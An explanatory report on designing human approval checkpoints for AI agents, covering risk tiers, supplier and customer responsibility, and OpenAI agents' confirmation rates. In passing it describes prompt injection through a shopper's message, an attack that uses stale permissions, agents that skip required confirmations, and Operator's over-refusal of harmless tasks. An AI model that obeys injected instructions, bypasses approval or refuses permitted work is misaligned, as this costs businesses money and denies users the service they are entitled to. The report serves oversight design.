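# Human approval and oversight of AI agents: matching checkpoints to risk, and dividing responsibility between supplier and customer

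## How AI agents act and where people can intervene

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools. While a chatbot can tell a shopper how to return a broken kettle, an agent connected to the shop's order system can refund the kettle, order a new one and correct the shopper's address. Many businesses buy their agents from a supplier, which provides the agent or the platform it runs on. The business that buys and uses the agent is the customer. An oversight model sets out who checks the agent's actions, when they check them, and what power they have to stop those actions. It divides these responsibilities between the supplier and the customer, and among the customer's staff.

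People argue about oversight of AI agents because it is expensive. Having a clerk approve every action uses up much of the labour the agent saved, but without any approval, the business may not discover a mistake until money has left its account.

### The agent loop

*Trustworthy agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that directs its own work in a loop. The model chooses a step, carries it out, observes the result and revises its plan, repeating until the job is finished or it has to ask a person something. Four components make this possible. The model makes the plans and choices. The harness is the surrounding software, including the instructions and limits the model runs under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach from there.

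Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, a law firm's article on liability in agent contracts, takes as its classic example a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, order replacement items and amend account details. Suppose a retailer buys such an agent, making the retailer the supplier's customer. A shopper writes to the retailer that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The harness passes her message to the model, along with the retailer's instructions and a list of the tools it can use. The model plans to find the order, check the returns policy, issue a refund and then reply to her.

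The model's next output is a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as "look up order 4471". The harness runs the lookup and returns the record to the model. The record shows a payment of £38 nine days ago, within the returns period, so the model produces another call, "refund £38 on order 4471". The payment system moves the money and returns a receipt. The model then writes the shopper a reply, and the loop ends.

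OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, for example by updating records or sending messages. Unlike the lookup, the refund changed something, so oversight mostly concerns calls like it. Reading data can also be dangerous, because the shopper's message might contain a line telling the agent to refund every order on the account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to process, and the model may follow them. The model can also make mistakes without an attacker, such as picking the wrong order, or sending a replacement and refunding the original as well.

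### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene at several points in the loop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends live monitoring and interruption during a task, mandatory approval at decision steps, and audit and reversal afterwards. Anthropic's coding product also has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent acts.

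| Point in the run | What the person does | With the refund agent | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | Approves or edits the plan | Reads "find order, refund, reply" | A wrong order number or amount that appears only later |
| Before one action | Approves or rejects a single tool call | Sees "refund £38 on order 4471" | One bad call among hundreds of good ones |
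| During the run | Watches actions as they happen | Follows a live list of refunds | A wrong refund that looks like all the others |
| During the run | Stops the agent | Halts it after a burst of refunds | The refunds it has already paid |
| After the run | Reviews completed actions | Checks last week's refunds | Losses that nobody can now recover |

"Human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies where in the loop the human is. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, point out that each position gives the person different information and imposes a different delay and workload. They also stress that the agent must ask before it commits an irreversible action, because a person asked afterwards is only being notified and has no control over it.

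The report on agents that accompanies *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It treats undoing the agent's effects as a separate task from stopping it. If the retailer stops its agent halfway through a complaint, a refund may already be paid and a replacement kettle still on order, and somebody has to find that out and fix it.

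### Three oversight models and what they cost

With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In after-the-fact review, a person checks all or a sample of the completed actions. Some writers use "over the loop" for a broader form of this review, in which people set the agent's objectives and assess its overall performance.

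*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs of three kinds of oversight. Approval before an action is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Live monitoring keeps the agent fast, but the watcher's attention fades, and the watcher needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Later review works for large volumes but finds harm to individuals late, and it depends on a record of what the agent did.

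To illustrate these trade-offs with invented numbers, suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one. Approving them all takes more than eight hours, and a shopper who writes at midnight waits until morning. If only refunds above £100 need approval, and there are 50 of those a day, checking takes 25 minutes. Reviewing a random 5% of refunds the next day also takes 25 minutes and delays nobody, but the money has gone by then, and any particular wrong refund has a 95% chance of being missed by the sample. Live watching also causes almost no delay, but it occupies one person for the whole shift, and attention tends to drift because most of the shift is uneventful.

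Few businesses need a single oversight model for the whole agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering the models by stakes, reserving approval for actions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement of this kind, called the escalation trigger. The agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, then stops and asks a person. On this view, autonomy is a harness setting that an operator can adjust for each tool. The retailer could let the agent answer questions with only later review, have someone watch the reorders, and hold large refunds for approval. A public body may have less freedom. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government agencies, requires a human in the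 loop or on the loop, which on its face rules out relying on later review alone.

### Instructions and enforced gates

Suppose the retailer writes in the agent's instructions, "Ask a manager before refunding more than £100." The model reads this instruction along with the rest of its input, and it usually asks a manager before making a larger refund. But a planted message or an ordinary error can still lead it to request a £300 refund without asking, and the money will be paid if the payment tool accepts the request.

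With an approval gate, the harness receives the call for £300 before the payment system does, checks it against a rule in its own code, and holds it until a manager approves. Nothing the model writes can change the rule. Similarly, Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the product allows, because the product, not the model, enforces permission rules.

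Suppliers use both methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Fifteen had approval during the run, 16 let users set limits on what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write policies for it. Many of those policies are in plain language and depend entirely on the model's compliance, which the paper describes as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". This may be a little harsh, since a well-trained model follows most instructions, but it is the right standard for a £300 payment. A customer who asks whether an agent "requires approval" for refunds should find out which of the two methods the supplier means.

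*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out the usual order of checks inside a gate. Rules that forbid an action come first and override the rest. Next come rules that allow low-risk actions without asking anyone, and a person decides whatever remains. The retailer might forbid account deletions, allow lookups and refunds under £25, and have a clerk decide everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary and never delegate that decision to the agent.

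A gate stops only the actions its rule covers. A limit of £100 per refund lets through four refunds of £90 on the same account, unless the rule also counts the total. A gate on refunds doesn't cover store credit if the agent issues credit through another tool. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate includes a scenario similar to the retailer's, in which a support agent checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored results. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the organisation had connected without a proper review, uses the stale permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check permissions each time a request arrives and to keep the agents separate.

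What an agent can access matters as much as when it must ask for approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat these as the two parts of permission design. If the refund agent has no connection to the payroll system, the retailer doesn't need an approval step for payroll.

### Reversibility and the reviewer's attention

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action. A clerk can restore an old delivery address in seconds, but that doesn't bring back a parcel already sent to the new one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) bases its approval gates on reversibility: safe, reversible actions proceed; recoverable actions proceed with a notice and a chance to undo; and irreversible or high-stakes actions, including sending money, wait for approval. The guide counts sending an email as recoverable, which seems generous, because an email promising a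 shopper £500 stays in her inbox.

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent working and no longer look closely at what they approve. Anthropic acknowledges that users of its products sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

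Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. Unlike fatigue, it can affect even the clerk's first request of the morning. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with anchoring: people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before they have formed their own. An approval screen that reads "Refund £380? Approve / Reject" shows the clerk the system's decision before the clerk has made one.

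An approval gate guarantees a pause, but whether anyone considers the request depends on how many requests there are and what the screen shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests displaying the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. It also suggests grouping related requests to reduce interruptions, though a clerk who approves five refunds with one click may well read only the first.

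### Who controls what

Olga Mack, a lawyer who runs the contracts company TermScout, writes on the legal site Above the Law that the supplier and the customer each control part of how an AI agent works. The supplier typically controls the model, its training data, the built-in guardrails and the timing of updates. The customer controls which systems the agent connects to, what instructions it receives and how it fits into the business. The customer also decides which permissions to grant and which staff will check the agent's work.

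The two halves depend on each other. The retailer can set a £100 approval limit only if the supplier has built a setting for one. Without that setting, the retailer's staff cannot hold a refund, even if the contract requires them to. The supplier may not know that the retailer has connected the agent to a live payment account with no daily cap. When something goes wrong, both companies have often contributed. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to be generous with loyal shoppers, and after a model update the agent applies that instruction more broadly. Refunds double over a weekend, and each company can blame the other's change.

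Mack argues that responsibility should follow control and visibility. A party that cannot influence an action, or cannot see it, should not carry full responsibility for it. Her test of visibility is whether the customer can establish, after any action, what the agent did, what triggered it, which system it touched, when, and whether a person validated it. This is a proposal for writing contracts, and courts are not bound to follow it. Separately, laws such as the EU AI Act impose oversight duties for some systems.

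Bristows reports that agent contracts typically require the customer to have people review and verify the agent's outputs and actions. The firm advises customers to resist sole responsibility for oversight where it is inappropriate or technically impossible. Mitchell and colleagues find that oversight now falls almost entirely to users, who mostly lack the means to do it. Suppliers have a reasonable case for part of this arrangement, because a retailer can judge whether a £100 goodwill refund makes sense for its business and a supplier serving thousands of businesses cannot. The case is weaker when the retailer cannot set approval checkpoints, has no log to read, or has an agent that works too fast for anyone to follow.

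A business in the retailer's position must therefore settle three questions. Which of the agent's actions need a person's approval beforehand, and which can someone watch as they happen or check afterward? What approval gates, monitoring tools and stop controls can the business require from the supplier? When is it fair for a contract to make the customer responsible for oversight, and when does that let the supplier escape liability for failures the customer could neither see nor prevent?

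## Singapore's framework: deciding which actions need approval

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes guidance on which agent actions should wait for a person's approval. Its publisher, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the government agency that regulates the country's telecoms and media and promotes its digital industries. The framework covers organisations that build their own agents and those, like the retailer, that buy them. IMDA released the first version on 22 January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and made a further update on 5 June.

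Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework may not stay voluntary. Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a minister told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them. A month later another minister, Jasmin Lau, said that "agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", as AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported.

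IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions: assessing and limiting the risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls and processes in place, and equipping end users to use the agent responsibly. The advice on approvals comes under accountability, but it also depends on the risk assessment and the controls. IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces to limits written in a prompt, and it tells organisations to test whether the agent goes to a person when it should. The retailer could try a £300 refund before launch and see whether anything stops it.

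### How IMDA rates risk

IMDA judges risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on how much error the business can tolerate in that area, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, how much it can change there, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own steps, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, and exposure to outside data. It also rises when an outside company provides or operates the agent, because the customer sees and controls less of it.

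The refund agent has a fairly simple task, and the retailer can make it simpler by giving the agent a fixed procedure. The agent scores badly on the other risk factors because it moves money, reads home addresses, takes in messages from strangers and comes from a supplier.

IMDA gives no weights for these factors and no formula for combining them. Its most useful detail is that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. By that test, an action can become harder to reverse over time. For example, staff can cancel an order for a replacement kettle with one click until the warehouse ships it.

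### Where the checkpoints go

IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints at which the agent must wait for approval, and it names four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, and anything that may trigger liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.
- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
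- Checkpoints that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA is very unlikely to intend this list to be applied literally. The refund agent would then need approval for almost every action, since every refund is a payment and every reply to a shopper is a communication. IMDA warns in the same document that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. One of its examples requires approval only for payments above a predefined amount, but it doesn't suggest an amount.

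The checkpoint for atypical behaviour could catch a string of £90 refunds to one account, which a £100 limit lets through.

IMDA expects automation bias to become a bigger problem as agents improve. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason before approving or rejecting it. If no reviewer is reachable, or the agent tries something that no policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

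Organisations should then audit the reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or modify the agent's actions and how long they take to decide, since a low override rate may mean they are rubber-stamping and a very quick response may mean they are fatigued. A low override rate is weak evidence either way, because a clerk who overrides one refund in 200 may have stopped reading, or the agent may be wrong only once in 200. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a more direct measure for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which is to count how many of a sample of the software's errors the reviewers accept, and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

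### What IMDA asks of outside suppliers

IMDA holds that an organisation that buys an agent stays accountable for it and should use the contract to set out each side's responsibilities, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. The organisation should ask the supplier to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide such features, IMDA tells the customer to consider another product, build its own, or give the agent a narrower task. By default, the drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, restricts agents built into purchased software to that software's own ecosystem.

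This works for a customer that can choose another supplier. It is less helpful for a small retailer, because IMDA sets out what to ask for but cannot make a supplier agree. The retailer can always narrow the agent's job, but it then pays for an agent it can only partly use.

### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and tools for building agents, offers its customers a simpler scheme. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes "autonomous" actions, which are low-risk and reversible, on its own. It also takes "notify" actions, which are medium-risk, but an operator is notified. It needs a person's explicit consent before taking "approve" actions, which are high-risk or irreversible.

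The customer writes the tiers as policies in a language called Cedar, and a gateway applies them before the agent can execute anything. An automated filter first removes clear policy violations, leaving the ambiguous cases for people. Each request includes a history of the agent's actions so far. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. AWS sells products for most of these steps, so it stands to gain from the advice, though the tiers would also work on other companies' software.

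A separate AWS scheme, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, covers changes to the agent itself. It requires a technical lead and a business owner to sign off before anyone increases an agent's autonomy or swaps its model. Doubling the refund limit would need this sign-off. Without such a rule, a manager under pressure could quickly move every action out of the approve tier.

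IMDA and AWS agree that approval should depend on impact and reversibility, that software outside the model should enforce it, and that an unanswered request shouldn't go through automatically. They differ on likelihood, which IMDA rates in detail and AWS leaves implicit in the terms "low", "medium" and "high". AWS has a notify tier, which IMDA's list of checkpoints lacks.

Neither scheme settles how to handle a tiny, irreversible action. Read literally, AWS's definition puts a £5 refund that the retailer can't recover in the approve tier. OpenAI's guide for builders of agents, as summarised in BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, includes large refunds among the actions to pass to a person, but the retailer still has to decide what "large" means.

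One of IMDA's case studies adds a tier that AWS lacks. Dayos, a business-software company, scored each type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments. However, Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, someone can reset it again, but that doesn't undo whatever the impostor read or copied in the meantime.

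### Sorting the refund agent's actions

The retailer could combine the AWS tiers with Dayos's prohibition. The amounts here are invented.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Autonomous | It changes nothing, though the log should show whose data the agent read |
| Refund up to £25 to the card that paid | Autonomous, with a weekly sample | The possible loss is too small to justify a check |
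| Refund £25 to £200 to the card that paid | Notify | The loss is bearable, and a clerk can cancel if the payment system holds the money for an hour |
| Refund more than £200 | Approve | The loss is large and the retailer may never recover it |
| Refund any amount to a different card | Approve | It is unusual, and it is what a thief would ask for |
| Order a replacement | Notify | Staff can cancel it until it ships |
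| Change an address with nothing in transit | Notify | Staff can restore the old one, and a notice to the shopper would expose a false request |
| Change an address with a parcel in transit | Approve | A stranger may receive the parcel |
| Promise compensation in writing | Approve | The retailer may have to honour it |
| Delete an account | Forbidden | It is permanent and has nothing to do with refunds |

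Four of these rows use the same refund tool, so the gate has to check the amount and destination card in each call, not just the tool's name. The hour's delay also matters, because a notification sent after the money has left comes too late to stop the refund.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the retailer has grown to 10,000 refunds a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking every refund would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten clerks working full shifts without a break. If refunds above £200 are the largest 2%, holding only those would mean 200 checks a day, which would take about 1 hour 40 minutes.

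Whether any single check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the retailer pays c and still loses L whenever an error gets past the reviewer, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is therefore worth making when

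p × L × d > c.

Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for deciding when a person should review a figure that software has read from a document.

If a clerk paid £18 an hour takes 30 seconds to check a refund, the check costs 15p. For a £40 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong, a clerk who catches half of all errors saves the retailer an expected 20p (1% × £40 × 0.5), or 5p after the cost of the check. The break-even refund is £30, which is why the table exempts refunds of up to £25 from the check.

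By that calculation, the retailer should also check every refund above £30, but the table sets the threshold at £200. The thresholds differ because d, the share of errors a clerk catches, can fall as the clerk checks more refunds. If a clerk on the five-hundredth refund of the day catches only a third of errors, checking a £40 refund saves about 13p and costs 15p. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent 64% of actions to that reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all of them, 57% did. Turan chose the fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show how quickly real people tire, but it does show why adding checks can make the existing ones less effective. A retailer has to measure d with its own clerks, at the volume they handle.

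### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses average losses, so it can reject a check that could prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a bulk operation has a one-in-a-million chance of losing £200,000. With d at 0.5, the check saves 10p on average, so under the rule the retailer should skip a check that costs 15p. A retailer that couldn't survive the loss should make the check anyway. The retailer also has no way of knowing that the chance is one in a million. Lonkar calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 consecutive cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000. For one in a million, the same formula gives about three million cases. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads one shopper's message may misread a hundred similar ones.

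L usually covers only the retailer's own loss. When the agent sends a parcel to the wrong address, a stranger learns what the shopper bought, and this harm to the shopper doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts. The retailer can add a figure for it to L, but the rule doesn't require this.

Small actions can also add up, even when each is permitted and none is worth checking alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a way to think about this. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the average cost per action as

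c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa).

The term βa makes unreviewed errors more harmful when they feed into other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the retailer should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. In the book's worked example, where errors do spread, the retailer should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the cost of review, and 92% when it is four fifths of that cost. If β were zero, it should review none in either case. The parameters are made up, but it is hard to dispute that an agent whose mistakes compound needs more checking than its actions would seem to need if judged individually.

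Delay, by contrast, is a reason to review fewer items. A clerk who spends 30 seconds checking one refund makes every shopper in the queue wait 30 seconds longer. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of office work, adds the cost of this waiting to the cost of the reviewer's time, so as the queue grows, only the riskier items remain worth reviewing. Reviewers also make mistakes. If the clerk wrongly rejects 1% of good refunds, and each rejection costs £10 in complaints and lost custom, these mistakes cost about 10p per check, twice the 5p gain from checking the £40 refund.

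### Disagreement about what is risky

All of this assumes people can agree on which tier an action belongs in. Turan tested the assumption on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard, and labelled each by hand as safe, needing approval or blocked. Three reviewers then labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One cautious reviewer marked 45 actions safe, while a pragmatic one marked 87.

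Turan's reviewers were three characters played by a language model, so some of the disagreement was built into their roles. But human raters have agreed only about as much. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse in 156 short scenarios. All three gave the same answer in only 79. On the simpler choice between acting and not acting, their agreement was 0.54 on a similar chance-corrected scale. Three students are a small sample, and neither study included a refund desk.

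Some evidence points the other way. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), human raters gave the same risk score to an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and raters can easily agree that often if most of the calls are harmless. They were also scoring actions the agent had already taken, which may be easier than deciding which actions to allow.

Fixed tiers don't remove this disagreement. They make someone resolve it once, in advance, where otherwise each clerk would resolve it differently on each shift. That is a real gain if the tiers use facts that software can check. "Refund above £200" and "card differs from the one that paid" mean the same thing to everyone, while "high-risk refund" doesn't. Pochampally found that three AI models, given an explicit written policy, made the right choice between acting and asking at least 97% of the time, so vague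 permission seems to be a large part of the problem. (At 10,000 refunds a day, 97% is still a good reason to have a gate.)

The retailer could ask a few people from finance, customer service and security to sort the actions into tiers separately, then compare answers. They can settle a disagreement that arises because one of them knows about a kind of fraud the others missed. But if they disagree only about how much risk to accept, more analysis won't identify the correct tier, and the person accountable for the losses has to choose.

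A supplier can still provide sensible defaults that each customer can change. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them or run commands, and users can loosen or tighten these settings for each project. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still require approval for a suspicious command, even if the user has already approved similar ones.

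## OpenAI's browser agents: confirmation, live supervision and refusal

OpenAI had to choose such defaults for agents that can use almost any website. It released the first, Operator, in January 2025. Operator viewed screenshots of a web browser and controlled it with a cursor and keyboard, so it could order groceries from a shop that had done nothing to support it. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and could also run code and connect to services such as Google Drive. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations.

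OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's risks and testing, describes how the company rated tasks and actions by the harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. Depending on the rating, the agent asked for confirmation, worked only while the user was present, or refused.

### Three levels of control

| Control | What triggers it | What the user sees | If nobody responds |
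|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The model judges that its next step will have an outside effect, such as a purchase or a sent email | A question describing the step | The agent waits and doesn't take the step |
| Watch mode | The agent is on a sensitive site, such as an email account | The agent at work, with a warning if the user leaves | The agent pauses until the user comes back |
| Refusal | The model recognises a task it should not do, such as a bank transfer | A message declining the task | Nothing happens, and nobody can approve the task |

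In one of OpenAI's examples of confirmation, a user asks Operator to delete every email with a certain label. Operator selects the emails and asks the user to confirm before it deletes them. The user can look at the selection before answering.

ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue on its own when the user didn't answer a request for feedback, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents. The entry separately lists checking out a shopping cart as a step that needs the user's input. A customer should therefore find out when an agent will wait indefinitely for an answer and when it will go ahead without one.

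Watch mode is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight that also checks that the human is there. In ChatGPT agent, it came on when, for example, the agent was browsing while logged in to an email or bank account, and it stayed on for the rest of the task. Software can detect most of what triggers it, such as the site's address and whether the user is active, but can't easily tell whether the person in front of the screen is reading it.

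OpenAI also gave Operator a takeover mode, in which the agent handed the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details. OpenAI said that Operator took no screenshots while the user typed.

Refusal covered banking transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions such as whether to accept a job applicant. But a cautious model also refuses harmless work. On OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals, Operator got 55% of cases right, while GPT-4o, its underlying model, got 90%. Some other limits were only rules for the user. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate decisions on matters such as credit, housing or insurance without human involvement.

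### How often the agents asked

OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. For a later version built on the o3 model, OpenAI reported 94%, and 100% for the financial transactions in the test.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports scores of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, and 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator. Both Operator scores are lower than OpenAI first reported. The test or its scoring had probably changed, so a difference of a point or two between these products means little. OpenAI says 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors.

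Results were better for the actions OpenAI considered critical. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These are the right actions to be strict about, but a perfect score is weaker evidence when the test is small. If the 607 tasks in the Operator test were spread evenly, each category had about 30. At 95% confidence, 30 successes in a row are consistent with an agent that misses nearly one confirmation in ten. The 99.9% figure for ChatGPT agent implies many more trials.

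When an agent fails to ask for confirmation, the action goes ahead, and the user may not know there was anything to check. At 92% recall, 80 of every 1,000 actions that needed approval would happen without it. Most of those would be harmless because the agent would have done the right thing anyway, but a missed confirmation can cause harm when the action is wrong.

Before adding its safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email sent to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a food order with the wrong item.

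OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That is roughly what 92% recall would achieve if users caught every error they were asked about, leaving about one of the 13. Suppose instead that they catch half, the figure used earlier for the retailer's clerk. Then the number of errors that get through is

13 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.5) ≈ 7,

and the reduction is 46%. The recall test can't show which estimate is closer, because it measures whether the model asks and not whether anyone reads the question.

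Both estimates also assume, in what seems an optimistic simplification, that the agent is no more likely to skip the question when it is making a mistake. If an agent mistakes a "Place order" button for a "Continue" button, that one error will make it both buy the wrong thing and fail to ask. Operator made at least one well-known bad purchase. In February 2025 it "went rogue", according to AARP, and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a *Washington Post* columnist.

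Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks unnecessary questions. An agent could score 100% by asking before every click, which would quickly exhaust its user. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a set of tests for deceptive behaviour.

The refusals were less reliable than the critical confirmations. Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a synthetic test set. In the July 2025 results, ChatGPT agent, the newest product, refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, while the two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98%. An agent that failed to refuse a task could still have asked for confirmation before moving any money, which is a good argument for having both controls.

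### What dots do by default

All these rates describe older models. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that dots launched on a newer one, GPT-6 Astra. A customer considering dots should ask OpenAI for the current model's confirmation rate for each type of action, with the number of trials.

A new dot starts with access only to its own computer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, an early hands-on account, Voorhees (2026) found that it asked for access to other tools as tasks required them, and that the requests didn't feel like annoying interruptions. This was one technology writer's experience over a few days, so it is weak evidence of how users would feel after many such requests.

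Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security-news site, describes the main controls listed in OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over. An "Always ask" setting makes the dot ask permission before it opens each new website. OpenAI also offers "Always allow" but doesn't recommend it.

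Since 2 December a dot can also use saved passwords to sign in to websites, once the user approves. The approval lasts as long as the login does. A user who lets a dot sign in to a shop's website on Monday may not have to approve the login again on Thursday, which would leave the confirmation before payment as the only safeguard.

Watch mode would be a poor fit for a dot, which could not work between conversations if it paused whenever its user left. Users can instead open an Activity view, which lists the dot's current and past tasks and the steps of each. Xcelcor recommends checking it once a week. A weekly check is after-the-fact review, so a bad booking may be past its cancellation date by the time the user notices it.

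OpenAI has also moved some control into settings. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, through which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. For the apps that people connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels of permission:

- "Always ask" requires approval even to read information.
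- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets minor changes through, while riskier ones may need approval or be denied.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts.

The standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus omit the last level, but it may be available for an individual app. When an action needs approval, ChatGPT shows a card naming the app and the proposed action, and the user can deny it or allow it once. Some users can also choose "Always allow", but these cards don't offer that option to members of an employer-managed workspace. ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action without showing a card.

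Businesses have two further defaults to check. On ChatGPT Enterprise, dots have been available to staff since 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A company that has made no decision about dots may already have them. OpenAI also sells workspace agents, which employees build for shared tasks. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data need human approval by default, but the agent's author can configure this. An author who finds the prompts annoying may loosen the requirement. The sign-off that AWS recommends before anyone increases an agent's autonomy would help prevent this.

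Dots can affect the refund desk even if the retailer never buys one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the shopper approves. That approval authorises only the request. The retailer still has to decide whether to pay, and it may receive many more requests than shoppers would have written themselves.

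### A gate in the customer's own software

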